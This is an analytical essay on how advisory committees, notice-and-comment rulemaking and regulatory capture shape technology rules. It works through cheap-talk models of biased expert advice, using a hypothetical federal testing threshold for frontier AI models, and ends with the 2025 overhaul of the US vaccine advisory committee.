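# How expert advisory bodies shape technology regulation, and what that implies for AI rules

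## How regulators take outside advice, and what capture means

Governments regulate technology mostly through agencies, which turn broad statutes into detailed, binding rules. Writing those rules takes technical knowledge, and many of the people who have it work for the companies that the rules will bind. Agencies therefore seek outside advice. In the United States they convene advisory committees, take written comments from the public, and occasionally negotiate a rule's text with the affected parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* traces this American habit to 1794, when George Washington appointed commissioners to look into the Whiskey Rebellion, a tax revolt.

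### One rule, from statute to court

Congress has passed no statute that would support a rule requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to run safety tests before release. The closest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin put forward in the House in July 2026. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework with a federal testing role, as Roll Call reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of mid-September,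 according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Suppose Congress orders an agency to set AI testing standards and leaves it to decide which models count, which dangers to test for and who runs the tests. By then, outsiders have had one chance to shape the rule, by lobbying over the statute that sets the limits of the agency's authority. The statute can also give them later chances, for instance by requiring the agency to set up an advisory committee or negotiate the text of the rule. An agency that already has enough authority can act without a new statute. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), the 1946 law that governs most federal rulemaking, gives any interested person the right to petition for a rule. Lawsuits, accidents and new scientific data can also trigger a rulemaking, according to a chart of the process by the consulting firm ICF (2003).

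Agency staff then write a draft. The Administrative Procedure Act does not specify how they should write it or whom they should consult. They can publish an advance notice asking for information, put questions to a committee, or telephone engineers at the companies concerned. Suppose the draft requires an outside laboratory to test each new model for 60 days before release. Staff who have never run such a test must have got that number from someone else, but the docket, the public file that holds the proposal, the comments and the final rule, may not show who suggested it.

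Next the draft goes to the White House, where the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews "significant" rules. These include rules with an economic effect of at least $100 million and rules that raise novel legal or policy issues, as explained in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks* (2025) from EELP, an environmental and energy law programme at Harvard. An AI testing rule would almost certainly qualify. OIRA examines the cost-benefit analysis, gathers objections from other agencies and checks that the rule fits the President's policy preferences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulation 101* notes that interested parties may ask for meetings with OIRA as well as with the agency.

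The agency now publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and usually takes comments for 30 to 90 days. A developer writes that a 60-day hold would delay urgent security fixes, because the draft treats a patched model as a new one. A university group writes that 60 days is too short to find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The agency has to consider both, and courts expect it to answer every "significant" comment. That word has no single definition, but one federal appeals court applies it to comments that raise a relevant point and would require a change in the proposal if the agency accepted them.

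The agency could agree with the developer and exempt security patches, but it could not at this point scrap testing and require a government licence instead. Courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that the affected parties should have seen it coming. A larger change needs a new proposal and another round of comments. This doctrine protects the public from surprises, but it also makes influence over the draft more valuable, because the draft limits how far comments can change the rule.

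OIRA reviews the rule again in its final form. The agency then publishes it with a statement of its basis and purpose, and the rule takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 if it is "major". Congress can still overturn it by a joint resolution that the President signs, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule. Anyone the rule harms can usually sue, and a court can strike it down as arbitrary, beyond the agency's authority or procedurally defective.

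Comments on a proposed rule can matter later in court. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule during litigation because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to address what would happen if the rule ended up covering only some of the intended states. Justice Barrett, in dissent, thought that the comments had not raised the point specifically and probably merited no response. A company with good lawyers will therefore write its comments for judges as well as the agency.

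An agency can skip the comment period for guidance documents and for rules where it shows "good cause", such as an emergency in which delay would do real harm. With good cause, it can issue an interim final rule, which is binding on publication, and take comments afterwards. Courts are supposed to read the exception narrowly, but agencies use it often. The Government Accountability Office found that they cited good cause for 77% of the major rules they issued without a proposal between 2003 and 2010, according to EELP. Agencies would be tempted to claim good cause for AI rules because the technology changes so quickly.

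### Three channels for outside advice

An advisory committee is a group that includes people from outside government and gives an agency collective advice that the agency need not follow. Members must be appointed by an official, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 requires balanced membership, advance notice and generally open meetings. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) reports 1,021 committees in fiscal 2023, 58% of them required by statute. The Department of Health and Human Services had 264, and the housing department had three. Most members and meetings deal with grants, so the committees that advise on rules are a minority. An agency does not have to respond to a committee's advice, but when a committee advises the President, the President must tell Congress within a year what action will follow, or why none will.

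In negotiated rulemaking, the agency and the affected parties try to agree on a text before the agency publishes a proposal. Seats go to representatives of the interests that the rule would significantly affect, normally no more than 25, and anyone who feels left out can apply. Even a unanimous deal does not bind the agency, and the text still has to go through public comment. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) cites an estimate that agencies had used the method for less than a tenth of one percent of rules. One reason is that the law requires agencies to consider whether a limited number of identifiable interests is at stake. For the imaginary testing rule, it would be easy to list the frontier developers but not the people whom a dangerous model might hurt.

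Regulators usually take outside advice through notice and comment, which is open to everybody. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 agencies over the decade to 2026, 30.6 million of them to the Federal Communications Commission. Many were copies of a campaign template, and the researchers could link only about 18% of comments to any agency response. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love attributes this to agencies citing comments, often ones they reject, to build a record that will stand up in court.

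### What counts as capture

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission created by the act would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older. Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads controlled their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

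In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit, above all to keep competitors out. GIS's *The intricacies of regulatory capture* recounts one example, the limits on trucks that protected rail freight. People have since applied the term "capture" to almost any regulatory failure, and Carpenter and Moss tried to narrow it. They define regulatory capture as the consistent or repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action.

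Their standard of proof follows from the definition. Anyone alleging capture must first give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong. They must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they need evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted on that intent effectively enough to account for an appreciable part of the result.

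Each step is harder than it looks. Engstrom (2013) stresses that claiming a departure from the public interest requires first defining the public interest, which leads to a difficult counterfactual. Carpenter, in a post on ProMarket, suggests the aims that Congress wrote into the statute as a workable benchmark. If the final version of the imaginary rule dropped the draft's outside laboratory and let developers test their own models, a critic would have to show that Congress wanted dangerous models caught before release and that self-testing catches fewer of them. The critic would also need records of developers pressing for the change, and some reason to think that the pressure worked. The charge of capture would fail if the agency dropped the laboratories because too few competent ones existed.

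Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of a rule, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no rule, or with a wholly new policy and agency. Capture can also make rules either more or less demanding. Stigler worried about rules that shut out newcomers. In AI, this would be a test so expensive that only the largest companies could pay for it. Carpenter and Moss think most of the plausible recent cases are instead what they call corrosive capture, in which industry gets a rule weakened or feebly enforced. An example would be an AI safety test that every model passes.

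An industry's support for a rule does not by itself show capture. OpenAI backs the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A plan to burden smaller rivals seems an unlikely motive, because the bill aims its duties at the largest developers. OpenAI may be attracted by the bill's promise of a single national standard in place of many state laws. That could be a sensible simplification, or it could be corrosive, since Carpenter and Moss count overriding state law among the tools of deregulation. OpenAI's executives may also think that audits make AI safer.

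Stigler would have inferred a rule's purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll saw that this method is flawed because every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. The federal standard for cotton dust in textile mills illustrates the problem. Once the large firms had met the standard, they stopped asking for changes to it, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, broad public support, or the general difficulty of changing American policy would explain the silence just as well.

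An industry can get a rule weakened and leave the public better off. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese imagines firms persuading a regulator to cut a rule's cost from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion. Lobbying saves them money, but the rule still costs them billions. If the first version cost far more than it was worth, cutting it back benefits everyone. Firms often know which requirements are unworkable, and a regulator that refuses to listen to them will write worse rules.

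Carpenter and Moss admit that the strict standard will miss some real capture, because companies rarely write down an intention to defeat the public interest. They consider the old Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business, the closest American case to a full demonstration, but even there the proof of industry intent and action is incomplete. Accusations of capture, however, are easy to make. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration and argues that the losers in a policy fight are readier than the winners to allege capture. The strict standard suits judgements about an agency's past, but officials choosing safeguards for a new rule cannot wait for that kind of proof. Carpenter and Moss accept that practical judgements will nearly always rest on inconclusive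 data.

### Influence, quality and legitimacy

Much of the disagreement about expert advice arises because studies measure different things, such as influence, quality and legitimacy. Influence means that an outsider caused the text or the decision to change. Quality means that the rule works better, for example because a testing requirement catches more dangerous models, or catches the same number at lower cost. Legitimacy means that the parties, including those who did not get what they wanted, accept the rule and how the agency made it.

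Most studies measure only influence, because the docket preserves the proposal, the comments and the final text, which researchers can compare. Spangher and colleagues used language models to match comments to rule provisions on a very large scale. Among comments paired with a provision the agency had modified, 10.8% had their wording taken directly into the rule, and the agency restated the substance of another 11.8%. For provisions that were new in the final rule, the figures were 26% and 32%. When people checked a sample of the direct borrowings, they confirmed 80%. Even as measures of influence, these figures are incomplete because, as Coglianese's essay points out, influence is a difference from what the regulator would otherwise have done, and no docket contains that. Staff may have already planned the change that a comment recommended.

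Judging whether the changes improved the rule is much harder. It would take years of data on outcomes under the rule, plus some estimate of outcomes under the version the agency abandoned. People also disagree about how to weigh costs and benefits, so two researchers with the same data could judge the rule differently.

Legitimacy is easier to study, since researchers can ask the participants. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes a study in which people who had negotiated a rule were happier with the information the process produced than people who had filed comments on conventional rules, and more likely to think they had affected the outcome. Their satisfaction is useful to an agency that needs cooperation, but it is weak evidence of quality, because the burden of the agreement may fall on people who did not take part.

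So a finding that advisers changed a rule could mean that they improved it or that they gained control of it. In the imaginary case, a developer's comment gets security patches exempted from the 60-day test. If the exemption covers only real patches, the agency has learned something and the rule is better. If developers can label any new model a patch, they now decide which models face testing. Either outcome would appear in the data as one successful comment. To tell them apart, one has to know what the adviser wanted, what the agency could check for itself, and how the rule performed afterwards.

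## What a biased expert can tell a regulator: the formal theory

The economic theory of advice also depends on what an adviser wants and what an agency can check. It starts from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who does not. The sender gives the receiver a message about it, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. Messages cost nothing and the receiver cannot check them, so economists call this "cheap talk". *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof of the paper's central theorem, which still holds.

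The imaginary testing rule fits the model with a small change. Suppose the agency has to pick a threshold score between 0 and 1 on a test of dangerous capabilities, and any AI model that scores above it must go to an outside laboratory. The leading developer's engineers know the right threshold, x, but the agency regards every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The agency wants to set the threshold at x. The developer wants x + b, because a higher threshold sends fewer of its models to the laboratory. The number b is the developer's bias, and both sides know it. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual threshold and the one it wanted. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani 2000), a paper on financial advisers that Britain's Financial Services Authority helped to fund, works through the algebra of this version.

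### Why only vague advice is believable

Suppose the agency believes whatever number the developer gives. If the right threshold is 0.40 and the developer's bias b is 0.05, the developer reports 0.45 and gets the threshold it wants. But the agency knows about the bias, so it starts subtracting 0.05 from every report. The developer then reports 0.50, the agency has to subtract more, and soon exact numbers carry no information.

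A vague report can be credible because the developer can then exaggerate only by a large step, which may raise the threshold further than it wants. With b = 0.05, the developer can credibly send three messages: the right threshold is below 0.133, between 0.133 and 0.467, or above 0.467. The agency responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. If the right threshold is 0.10, the developer would like 0.15. The honest message gets it 0.067, which is 0.083 too low, and the next message up gets it 0.300, which is 0.15 too high, so the developer tells the truth. The first cut-off is 0.133 because at that point the developer wants 0.183, halfway between the two outcomes, and has no preference between the messages.

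The three ranges have widths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with each range 4b (here 0.2) wider than the one below it. A developer that reports a low threshold is speaking against its own interest, so the agency can believe a fairly precise report, but it learns much less when the developer reports a high threshold.

The widening also limits the number of messages. With N ranges, the extra widths add up to 2N(N−1)b, which must be below 1 because the ranges have to fit between 0 and 1 with room left for the first. For b = 0.05, three messages use 0.6 and four would need 1.2, so there can be at most three. The agency's expected squared error is 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3, which with three messages is 0.0159, or a typical miss of about 0.13. With no advice, the agency would set the threshold at 0.5 and have an expected squared error of 1/12, or 0.0833.

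At b = 0.2 the developer can send only two credible messages: that the right threshold is below 0.1, or that it is above. Nine times out of ten it will send the second, and the agency will set the threshold at 0.55. The error is then 0.0608, only about a quarter less than the agency would make alone. At b = 0.3 even two credible messages would require a range of possible thresholds wider than 1.2, and the range is only 1 wide. The agency therefore does best to ignore the developer, and its error is 0.0833, the same as with no advice.

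These figures are best cases because they are calculated for the equilibrium with the most messages. An equilibrium here is a pattern of reporting and listening that neither side gains by departing from alone. Crawford and Sobel showed that both sides would prefer the one with the most messages before the expert learns the facts, but a new agency and an industry that distrusts it might not reach it. The model always has another equilibrium, in which the agency ignores everything the developer says and the developer therefore has no reason to say anything useful.

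The developer's bias also raises its own expected loss. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) restates a result from the 1982 paper that the expert's expected loss equals the decision-maker's plus b². For b = 0.05, the developer's expected loss is 0.0184. If it could commit in advance to reporting the exact truth, that loss would fall to 0.0025. So even a self-interested company has a reason to want its claims checked.

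### Letting the expert decide

The agency could also let the developer set the threshold instead of asking for advice. The developer would always choose x + b, so the squared error would be b². The table compares this with advice, and with a limited form of delegation in which the developer may choose any threshold up to a cap of 1 − b.

| Bias b | Credible messages | Error with advice | Error if the expert decides | Error if the expert decides under a cap |
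|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 1 (worthless) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

In this model, full delegation beats advice whenever the advice has any value, and it still beats deciding without advice until b reaches about 0.289. Wouter Dessein extended the result to a wider class of preferences and beliefs. In Ottaviani's summary, delegation wins as long as the expert's bias is small enough. It wins because its error shrinks faster as the bias falls. For small b, the error is b² with delegation and roughly b/3 with advice. At b = 0.01, the developer can send seven messages and the agency still has an error of about 0.0033, which is 33 times the 0.0001 under delegation. A rule chosen by the expert uses everything the expert knows and misses by a small, constant amount, while an agency that takes advice corrects for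 the bias but loses most of the detail.

Delegation works here because the agency commits in advance to accept the developer's choice. Without that commitment, an agency that hears an honest 0.40 from the developer will set 0.40, and the developer, expecting this, gives a vaguer report. If the agency could promise to accept 0.45, it would learn the truth. Real agencies would find this promise hard to keep because they must consider objections to whatever they propose, and somebody will object to 0.45. A firm commitment is easier where a statute or standing rule delegates the task, as when the Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' own staff certify parts of an aircraft.

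A cap improves on full delegation because the developer always errs upwards. Goltsman and colleagues proved that for any bias up to one half, a cap is the best binding rule, even if the agency may use lotteries. At b = 0.3 the cap is 0.7, and the agency does much better than it would by deciding alone, although without a binding rule the developer's advice would be useless. But the agency has to know b to set the cap correctly.

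The table does not make the case for self-regulation, because squared error treats a threshold that is too high the same as one that is too low. If a high threshold lets a dangerous model out and a low one only wastes laboratory time, then an error that always favours the developer does more harm than the table shows. The agency's errors average out to zero under advice, while under delegation every rule leans towards the industry, which is part of what Carpenter and Moss mean by capture. The public may still be better off under delegation because its rules track the facts more closely, so a rule's bias alone is not enough to judge it.

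The result also requires a decision with many possible values. If the choice is yes or no, and the agency follows the expert's recommendation whenever it is worth hearing, then advising has the same effect as deciding.

The model also assumes that the expert already knows x, but in real rulemaking, companies choose which studies to run. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert decide what to learn when the expert's ideal decision and the decision-maker's overlap only partly. An expert who will make the decision finds out what is best for the expert and does it. But an expert who must persuade someone else expects self-serving research to be discounted, and in some cases responds by gathering information that is equally useful to both. In those cases, asking the expert for advice works better than delegating the decision. This may be the more relevant finding for AI, where much of the evidence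 about dangerous capabilities does not exist until somebody decides to run the test. A developer that can set its own threshold has little reason to look for results that would lower it.

### Adding a second expert

An agency that distrusts the developer might consult a second expert. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, extended the 1982 model to a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. They found that consulting both is never better than consulting one if the experts are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed.

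A second developer that also wants a high threshold has no reason to correct the first when it inflates its report. A safety group that wants the threshold lower than x does have a reason, and the first developer knows this when it decides how much to inflate. Even so, two opposed experts who each speak once will not reveal everything. Krishna and Morgan found that the whole truth could come out if the experts debate and the first gets a chance to rebut.

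That last result is fragile. Lu (2017) studied several experts who each observe the facts with some error, and asked which equilibria survive when the regulator allows for a broad range of such errors. Full revelation does not survive, because honest experts can now disagree by accident, so a contradiction no longer proves that somebody lied. The experts' reports become ranges again, as in the one-expert model. Lu still found it desirable to consult experts whose biases are small and opposite, so opponents help most when neither is extreme. A committee that pairs a trade association with a group that wants no AI at all may tell a regulator less than its balanced membership suggests.

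So far we have assumed that the second expert already has the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who will gather them. Suppose the agency wants two investigations, one into evidence for a stricter rule and one into evidence for a looser rule. Each costs $100,000 in effort that the agency cannot observe, and each has a 40% chance of finding any. If both succeed, or neither does, the evidence balances and the rule stays as it is. The agency can base pay only on whether the rule changes.

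If the agency hires one neutral investigator for both jobs, the second investigation may undo the first. An investigator who has found a case for a stricter rule earns the bonus by stopping there. To make both searches worthwhile, the bonus would have to be $1.25 million, and the agency would expect to pay $600,000 for work that costs $200,000. If the chance of success were one half or more, no bonus would be large enough. If the agency instead hires two partisan advocates and pays each only if the rule moves in that advocate's direction, a bonus of about $417,000 is enough. The expected bill is then $200,000, the cost of the two investigations.

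Advocates will also hide any evidence they find that hurts their side, so the arrangement depends on the other side being able to find it too. In a rulemaking on AI testing, developers already pay for their own advocate, but nobody is obliged to pay for one on the other side. If no opposing advocate looks for evidence of harm, the agency may take its absence from the docket as a sign that there is no harm.

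### Where the assumptions fail

For technical evidence, the weakest assumption in cheap talk models is that the regulator cannot check anything. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts these with models, beginning with Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which claims are verifiable, so the expert may withhold information but cannot lie. A developer with strong evidence for a threshold of 0.9 will show it. The agency infers that a silent developer has nothing so good, so a developer with evidence for 0.8 will want to show that too. The same reasoning applies at each lower threshold, until the agency treats silence as an admission of having the weakest evidence and the developer's bias stops mattering.

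The argument holds only if the agency can tell a sound result from an unsound one and knows which evidence the developer holds. Agency staff can check a benchmark score if they can run the model themselves. They cannot check a forecast of how many security fixes a 60-day hold would delay, or an estimate of compliance costs in five years' time. A developer can also truthfully answer that it never ran the experiment. So the 1982 model still describes advice about costs, forecasts and unrun tests, but it is too pessimistic about measurements that the agency can repeat. Kartik's own model covers the cases in between, where an expert can lie but faces a penalty for it. Much of the evidence in a docket probably belongs there, since a company that deceives a federal agency risks prosecution.

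An agency can gain from its own expertise even if it can't check everything. Suppose its staff can work out only whether the right threshold lies in the upper or lower half of the scale. With b = 0.2, the developer's advice, which was slightly informative before, becomes uninformative because the bias is too large for the narrower range. The agency's error still falls from 0.0608 to 0.0208, below the 0.04 it would get by letting the developer decide. With b = 0.05, the developer still has two credible messages, and the error falls from 0.0159 to 0.0077. At that level of bias, letting the developer decide gives an error of 0.0025, which is better than the agency can do alone until its staff can narrow the range to about a sixth of the scale.

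The model also assumes that the agency knows the expert's bias, b. An agency that does not know b cannot discount a report properly or place a cap, which is one practical argument for making advisers disclose who pays them. Ottaviani studied a related problem, in which the expert cannot tell whether the listener is sophisticated or will take the advice literally. If half of the listeners are naive and b is 0.05, there is an equilibrium in which the expert inflates every report by 0.10. Sophisticated listeners subtract 0.10 and learn the exact truth. Naive listeners are left with a squared error of 0.01, four times what it would be if the expert knew they were naive. A developer that sends the same briefing to a specialist agency and to a legislature with no technical staff is in roughly this position. It would have reason to exaggerate more because the agency will discount the briefing, and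 the legislature would be misled further as a result.

Crawford and Sobel allowed one message, but regulators and companies meet for years. The gains from extra meetings are limited. Goltsman and colleagues let the two sides talk for any finite number of rounds and compared the outcome with the best that a neutral mediator could achieve by taking the expert's report and making a non-binding recommendation. If the expert's bias, b, is below 1/8, two rounds of talk can do as well as the mediator. Between 1/8 and 1/2, no finite number of rounds can. Above 1/2, talking is useless with or without a mediator. After some reports, the best mediator must choose the recommendation at random, so that the expert cannot be sure which one will follow. A mediator who only passed on or trimmed the expert's report would add nothing, because the expert could do that alone. An agency would probably struggle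 to defend a deliberately random recommendation in court.

Advisers who deal with an agency repeatedly also have a reputation to protect, which ought to restrain exaggeration, at least when the facts come out soon enough for the agency to remember who was wrong. Ottaviani points to a literature in which reputation also distorts advice, even when the adviser has no stake in the decision and cares only about looking competent. Such an adviser may, for instance, stay close to what everyone already believes. AI forecasts may take years to resolve, and staff on both sides change jobs, so reputation is probably a weak check on claims about AI risk and a stronger one on claims about recent tests.

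### What data could show

Economists have tested cheap talk extensively in the laboratory, and Blume, Lai and Lim survey the experiments. The theory is harder to test in rulemaking because nobody observes x, but researchers can look for its implications in records of votes, comments and final rules.

Regulators should follow an adviser less closely as the adviser's stake grows, and should give more weight to a company that argues against its own interest than to one that argues for it. Data on committee votes and members' financial ties allow a partial test of these predictions. In the basic model, biased advice makes an agency's rules less precise but does not shift them towards the adviser's interests on average, provided the agency knows the bias and keeps the final decision. When rules consistently lean towards advisers' interests, as they would under capture, the model therefore implies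 that the agency did not know the bias, did not discount for it, or had in effect handed over the decision.

Advisers with opposing biases should improve decisions where like-minded advisers do not. An agency should learn little more from ten developers who all want a higher threshold than from one, unless their comments contain different checkable facts. It should learn more from a comment by the other side, especially when neither side is extreme. Researchers could test this by comparing dockets in which only one side commented with dockets in which both did, though they would have to allow for other differences between contested and quiet rules.

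An adviser's interests should affect the outcome less when the agency can verify the adviser's claims. If staff can rerun the test, a biased company's evidence is nearly as good as anyone's, and its financial stake should predict very little about the rule. The stake should predict much more if the agency takes the company's word. A count of accepted comments may also make an agency with strong staff look unresponsive, because the agency already knew most of what the commenters could credibly tell it.

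## Who gets appointed to advisory committees

Models of cheap talk take the adviser as given, but officials choose the members of an advisory committee, and therefore the members' biases and knowledge. The Federal Advisory Committee Act limits that choice, though less than its wording suggests.

### What the Act requires

Before a committee can meet, the agency must file a charter that gives its purpose, duties, expected cost and the official it reports to. Charters expire after two years unless the agency renews them. Congress set this limit to get rid of committees that were no longer useful, but renewal also gives officials a regular chance to rewrite a committee's job.

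Membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and in relation to the committee's work. The Act sets no quotas for industries, professions or parties, and the agency that wants the advice usually appoints the members. Courts have struggled to apply the standard. In 1989 a consumer group complained that a federal committee on microbes in food had no consumer advocate. The three appeals judges wrote separate opinions, and one thought the standard too vague for any court to enforce. In 2020 another appeals court, the First Circuit, held in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* that judges may review whether the balance an agency chose is fair, though it accepted that an agency can strike many different balances.

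The Act also requires safeguards against inappropriate influence on a committee's advice by special interests or by "the appointing authority", the official who picks the members. Congress recognized in 1972 that officials, as well as industries, could distort that advice. But it did not say what counts as inappropriate, and a secretary who appoints like-minded people can always say that the members made up their own minds.

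The agency must announce meetings in the Federal Register, normally at least 15 days ahead, and a federal officer must approve the agenda and attend. The public can watch and submit statements. The agency can close a meeting for reasons such as protecting classified information, personal privacy or trade secrets.

Kevin Karty's *Closure and Capture in Federal Advisory Committees* (2002) connects closed meetings with capture. This makes sense, because a member can argue a company's case more freely when its critics are not in the room. But the number of closed meetings is weak evidence of capture, because most meetings deal with grants, and reviewers close those to protect applicants' unpublished ideas. A fair test would compare committees that advise on similar rules and account for how many trade secrets each one handles. A committee on AI testing would handle many, so its meetings might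 be closed just when members discuss the developers' own test results, which outsiders most need to check.

### Ways around the Act

Much committee work happens in subcommittees. Under government-wide regulations, a subcommittee that reports to its parent committee rather than directly to the agency generally does not have to meet in public. The parent committee is supposed to deliberate on what it receives, but whoever drafts the text has a large say in the result. On the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines, work groups study the research and draft the text that the full committee votes on.

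The Act covers only collective advice, so an agency can consult twelve engineers without a charter or balanced membership if it asks for their individual opinions rather than a joint view. Groups made up entirely of federal officials are also exempt. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington applied that exemption to Vice President Cheney's energy task force. The plaintiffs alleged that industry lobbyists regularly took part in its work, but the court held that outsiders without a vote or veto were not members.

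In 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used this freedom to convene expert panels, separate from its standing committees under the Act, on talc, infant formula, hormone therapy for menopause and antidepressants in pregnancy. The agency picked the panellists, who gave individual views and took no formal vote. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the antidepressant panel badly unbalanced. In November 2025, four months after the hormone panel met, the FDA announced that it would remove most of the boxed warnings on hormone therapy. That may have been a good decision, since many menopause specialists had long thought the warnings overstated. But a panel made up largely of people who favoured the change was a poor way to test the case against it.

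### Two kinds of member

Outsiders on a committee usually serve either as special government employees or as representative members. A special government employee is appointed for personal expertise and may work for the government at most 130 days a year. These members file confidential financial reports with the agency's ethics officials. A criminal statute bars them from working on a particular matter that affects their own or their employer's financial interests. The agency can waive the bar if its need for the person outweighs the conflict of interest, and the public can request copies of the waivers.

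Representative members speak for an interest group, such as manufacturers, unions or patients. They do not have to report their finances, and the criminal conflict-of-interest statute does not apply to them. The reasoning is that everybody knows which side they are on. This fits the theory of advice fairly well, because an agency that knows an adviser's bias can allow for it.

The scheme fails when a member is given the wrong label. Suppose an agency choosing a committee for its AI testing rule considers a professor who earns consulting fees from a large developer. As a special government employee, the professor would have to tell the agency about the fees. As a "representative" of academic computer science, the professor could keep quiet about them, and the other members would assume they were hearing from a neutral expert. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office reported that some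 departments were appointing nearly all their members as representatives, including people they wanted for independent advice. A discipline, unlike a trade association, has no side to represent, so those departments could not tell a member's bias from the label, which also excused the member from disclosing it.

Committee members correctly classified as special government employees can still have conflicts of interest on broad rules. An ethics regulation lets them work on matters of general application that affect their employers, provided the employer is affected only as part of a class. A developer's employee could therefore advise on a testing rule for all developers, but not on whether their own company had passed its test. The exemption covers interests that come from a job, but not others, such as shares in the company.

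### Committees and the White House

Feinstein and Hemel (2020), in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, found that advisory committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. They used campaign contributions to estimate the politics of more than 1,000 randomly chosen committee members from 21 years and four administrations, two of each party. Members' views followed the party in the White House, not the current Congress or the Congress that had created the committee. Financial disclosure would not show whether officials choose advisers who share their politics.

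Using records from sixteen cabinet-level agencies over two decades, the same study found that agencies were more likely to create and convene policy committees when their career staff disagreed with the administration. Republican administrations relied on them more at agencies with liberal staff, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, and Democratic administrations did so at agencies with conservative staff, such as the Pentagon. Feinstein and Hemel call the committees a "shallow state", advisers who change with elections and give political appointees a second source of expertise when the permanent staff resist them.

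Their four case studies suggest that this sometimes works. Under President Clinton, appointees at the Pentagon used a committee on women in the services to carry out their plans over the objections of career staff. Appointees under George W. Bush did the same with the CDC's committee on childhood lead poisoning. Under President Obama, career staff at the immigration enforcement agency defeated a committee's attempt to reform family detention. The outcome of the last case, the Environmental Protection Agency's clean-air committee under President Trump, was still undecided when they wrote.

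Political contributions are decent evidence about who gets appointed. If every administration drew on the same pool of experts without regard to politics, the average leaning of appointees who donate should not change with the presidency. But people may also be more willing to serve a president they like, which could cause such a change without any official screening for loyalty. Donation records also don't show the leanings of people who never give, and the sample of administrations includes only three changes of party.

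Contributions reveal much less about the advice that committees give. A toxicologist who gives to Democrats may read a dose-response curve the same way as one who gives to Republicans, and a committee that leans one way on average may still include people who disagree on the question in front of it. Donations also don't reveal consulting contracts. The study shows that the fair-balance rule has not kept presidents from choosing like-minded advisers, but not that those advisers told agencies anything that other qualified people would have disputed. To test that, researchers need records of individual judgements, such as votes on the FDA's drug committees.

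### The vaccine committee

The dispute over ACIP tested how much the fair-balance rule can do when an official replaces a whole committee at once. ACIP has more power than the word "advisory" suggests. Once the CDC's director adopts its recommendation of a vaccine, federal law requires most private insurers to cover that vaccine free of charge. The rules for Medicaid and veterans' benefits also refer to the committee's work. Under the Vaccines for Children programme, the committee's own list determines which vaccines the government buys for low-income children.

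On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-time critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. He announced replacements two days later and appointed more in September and January. Kennedy said the old committee was full of conflicts of interest and endorsed vaccines too readily. His department added that without the dismissals the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

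The new members voted to stop recommending flu shots that contain the preservative thimerosal. They also stopped routinely recommending Covid vaccination and left it to individual decision. By 8 votes to 3, they did the same for hepatitis B vaccination of babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. On 5 January 2026, the CDC bypassed even the new committee and cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11.

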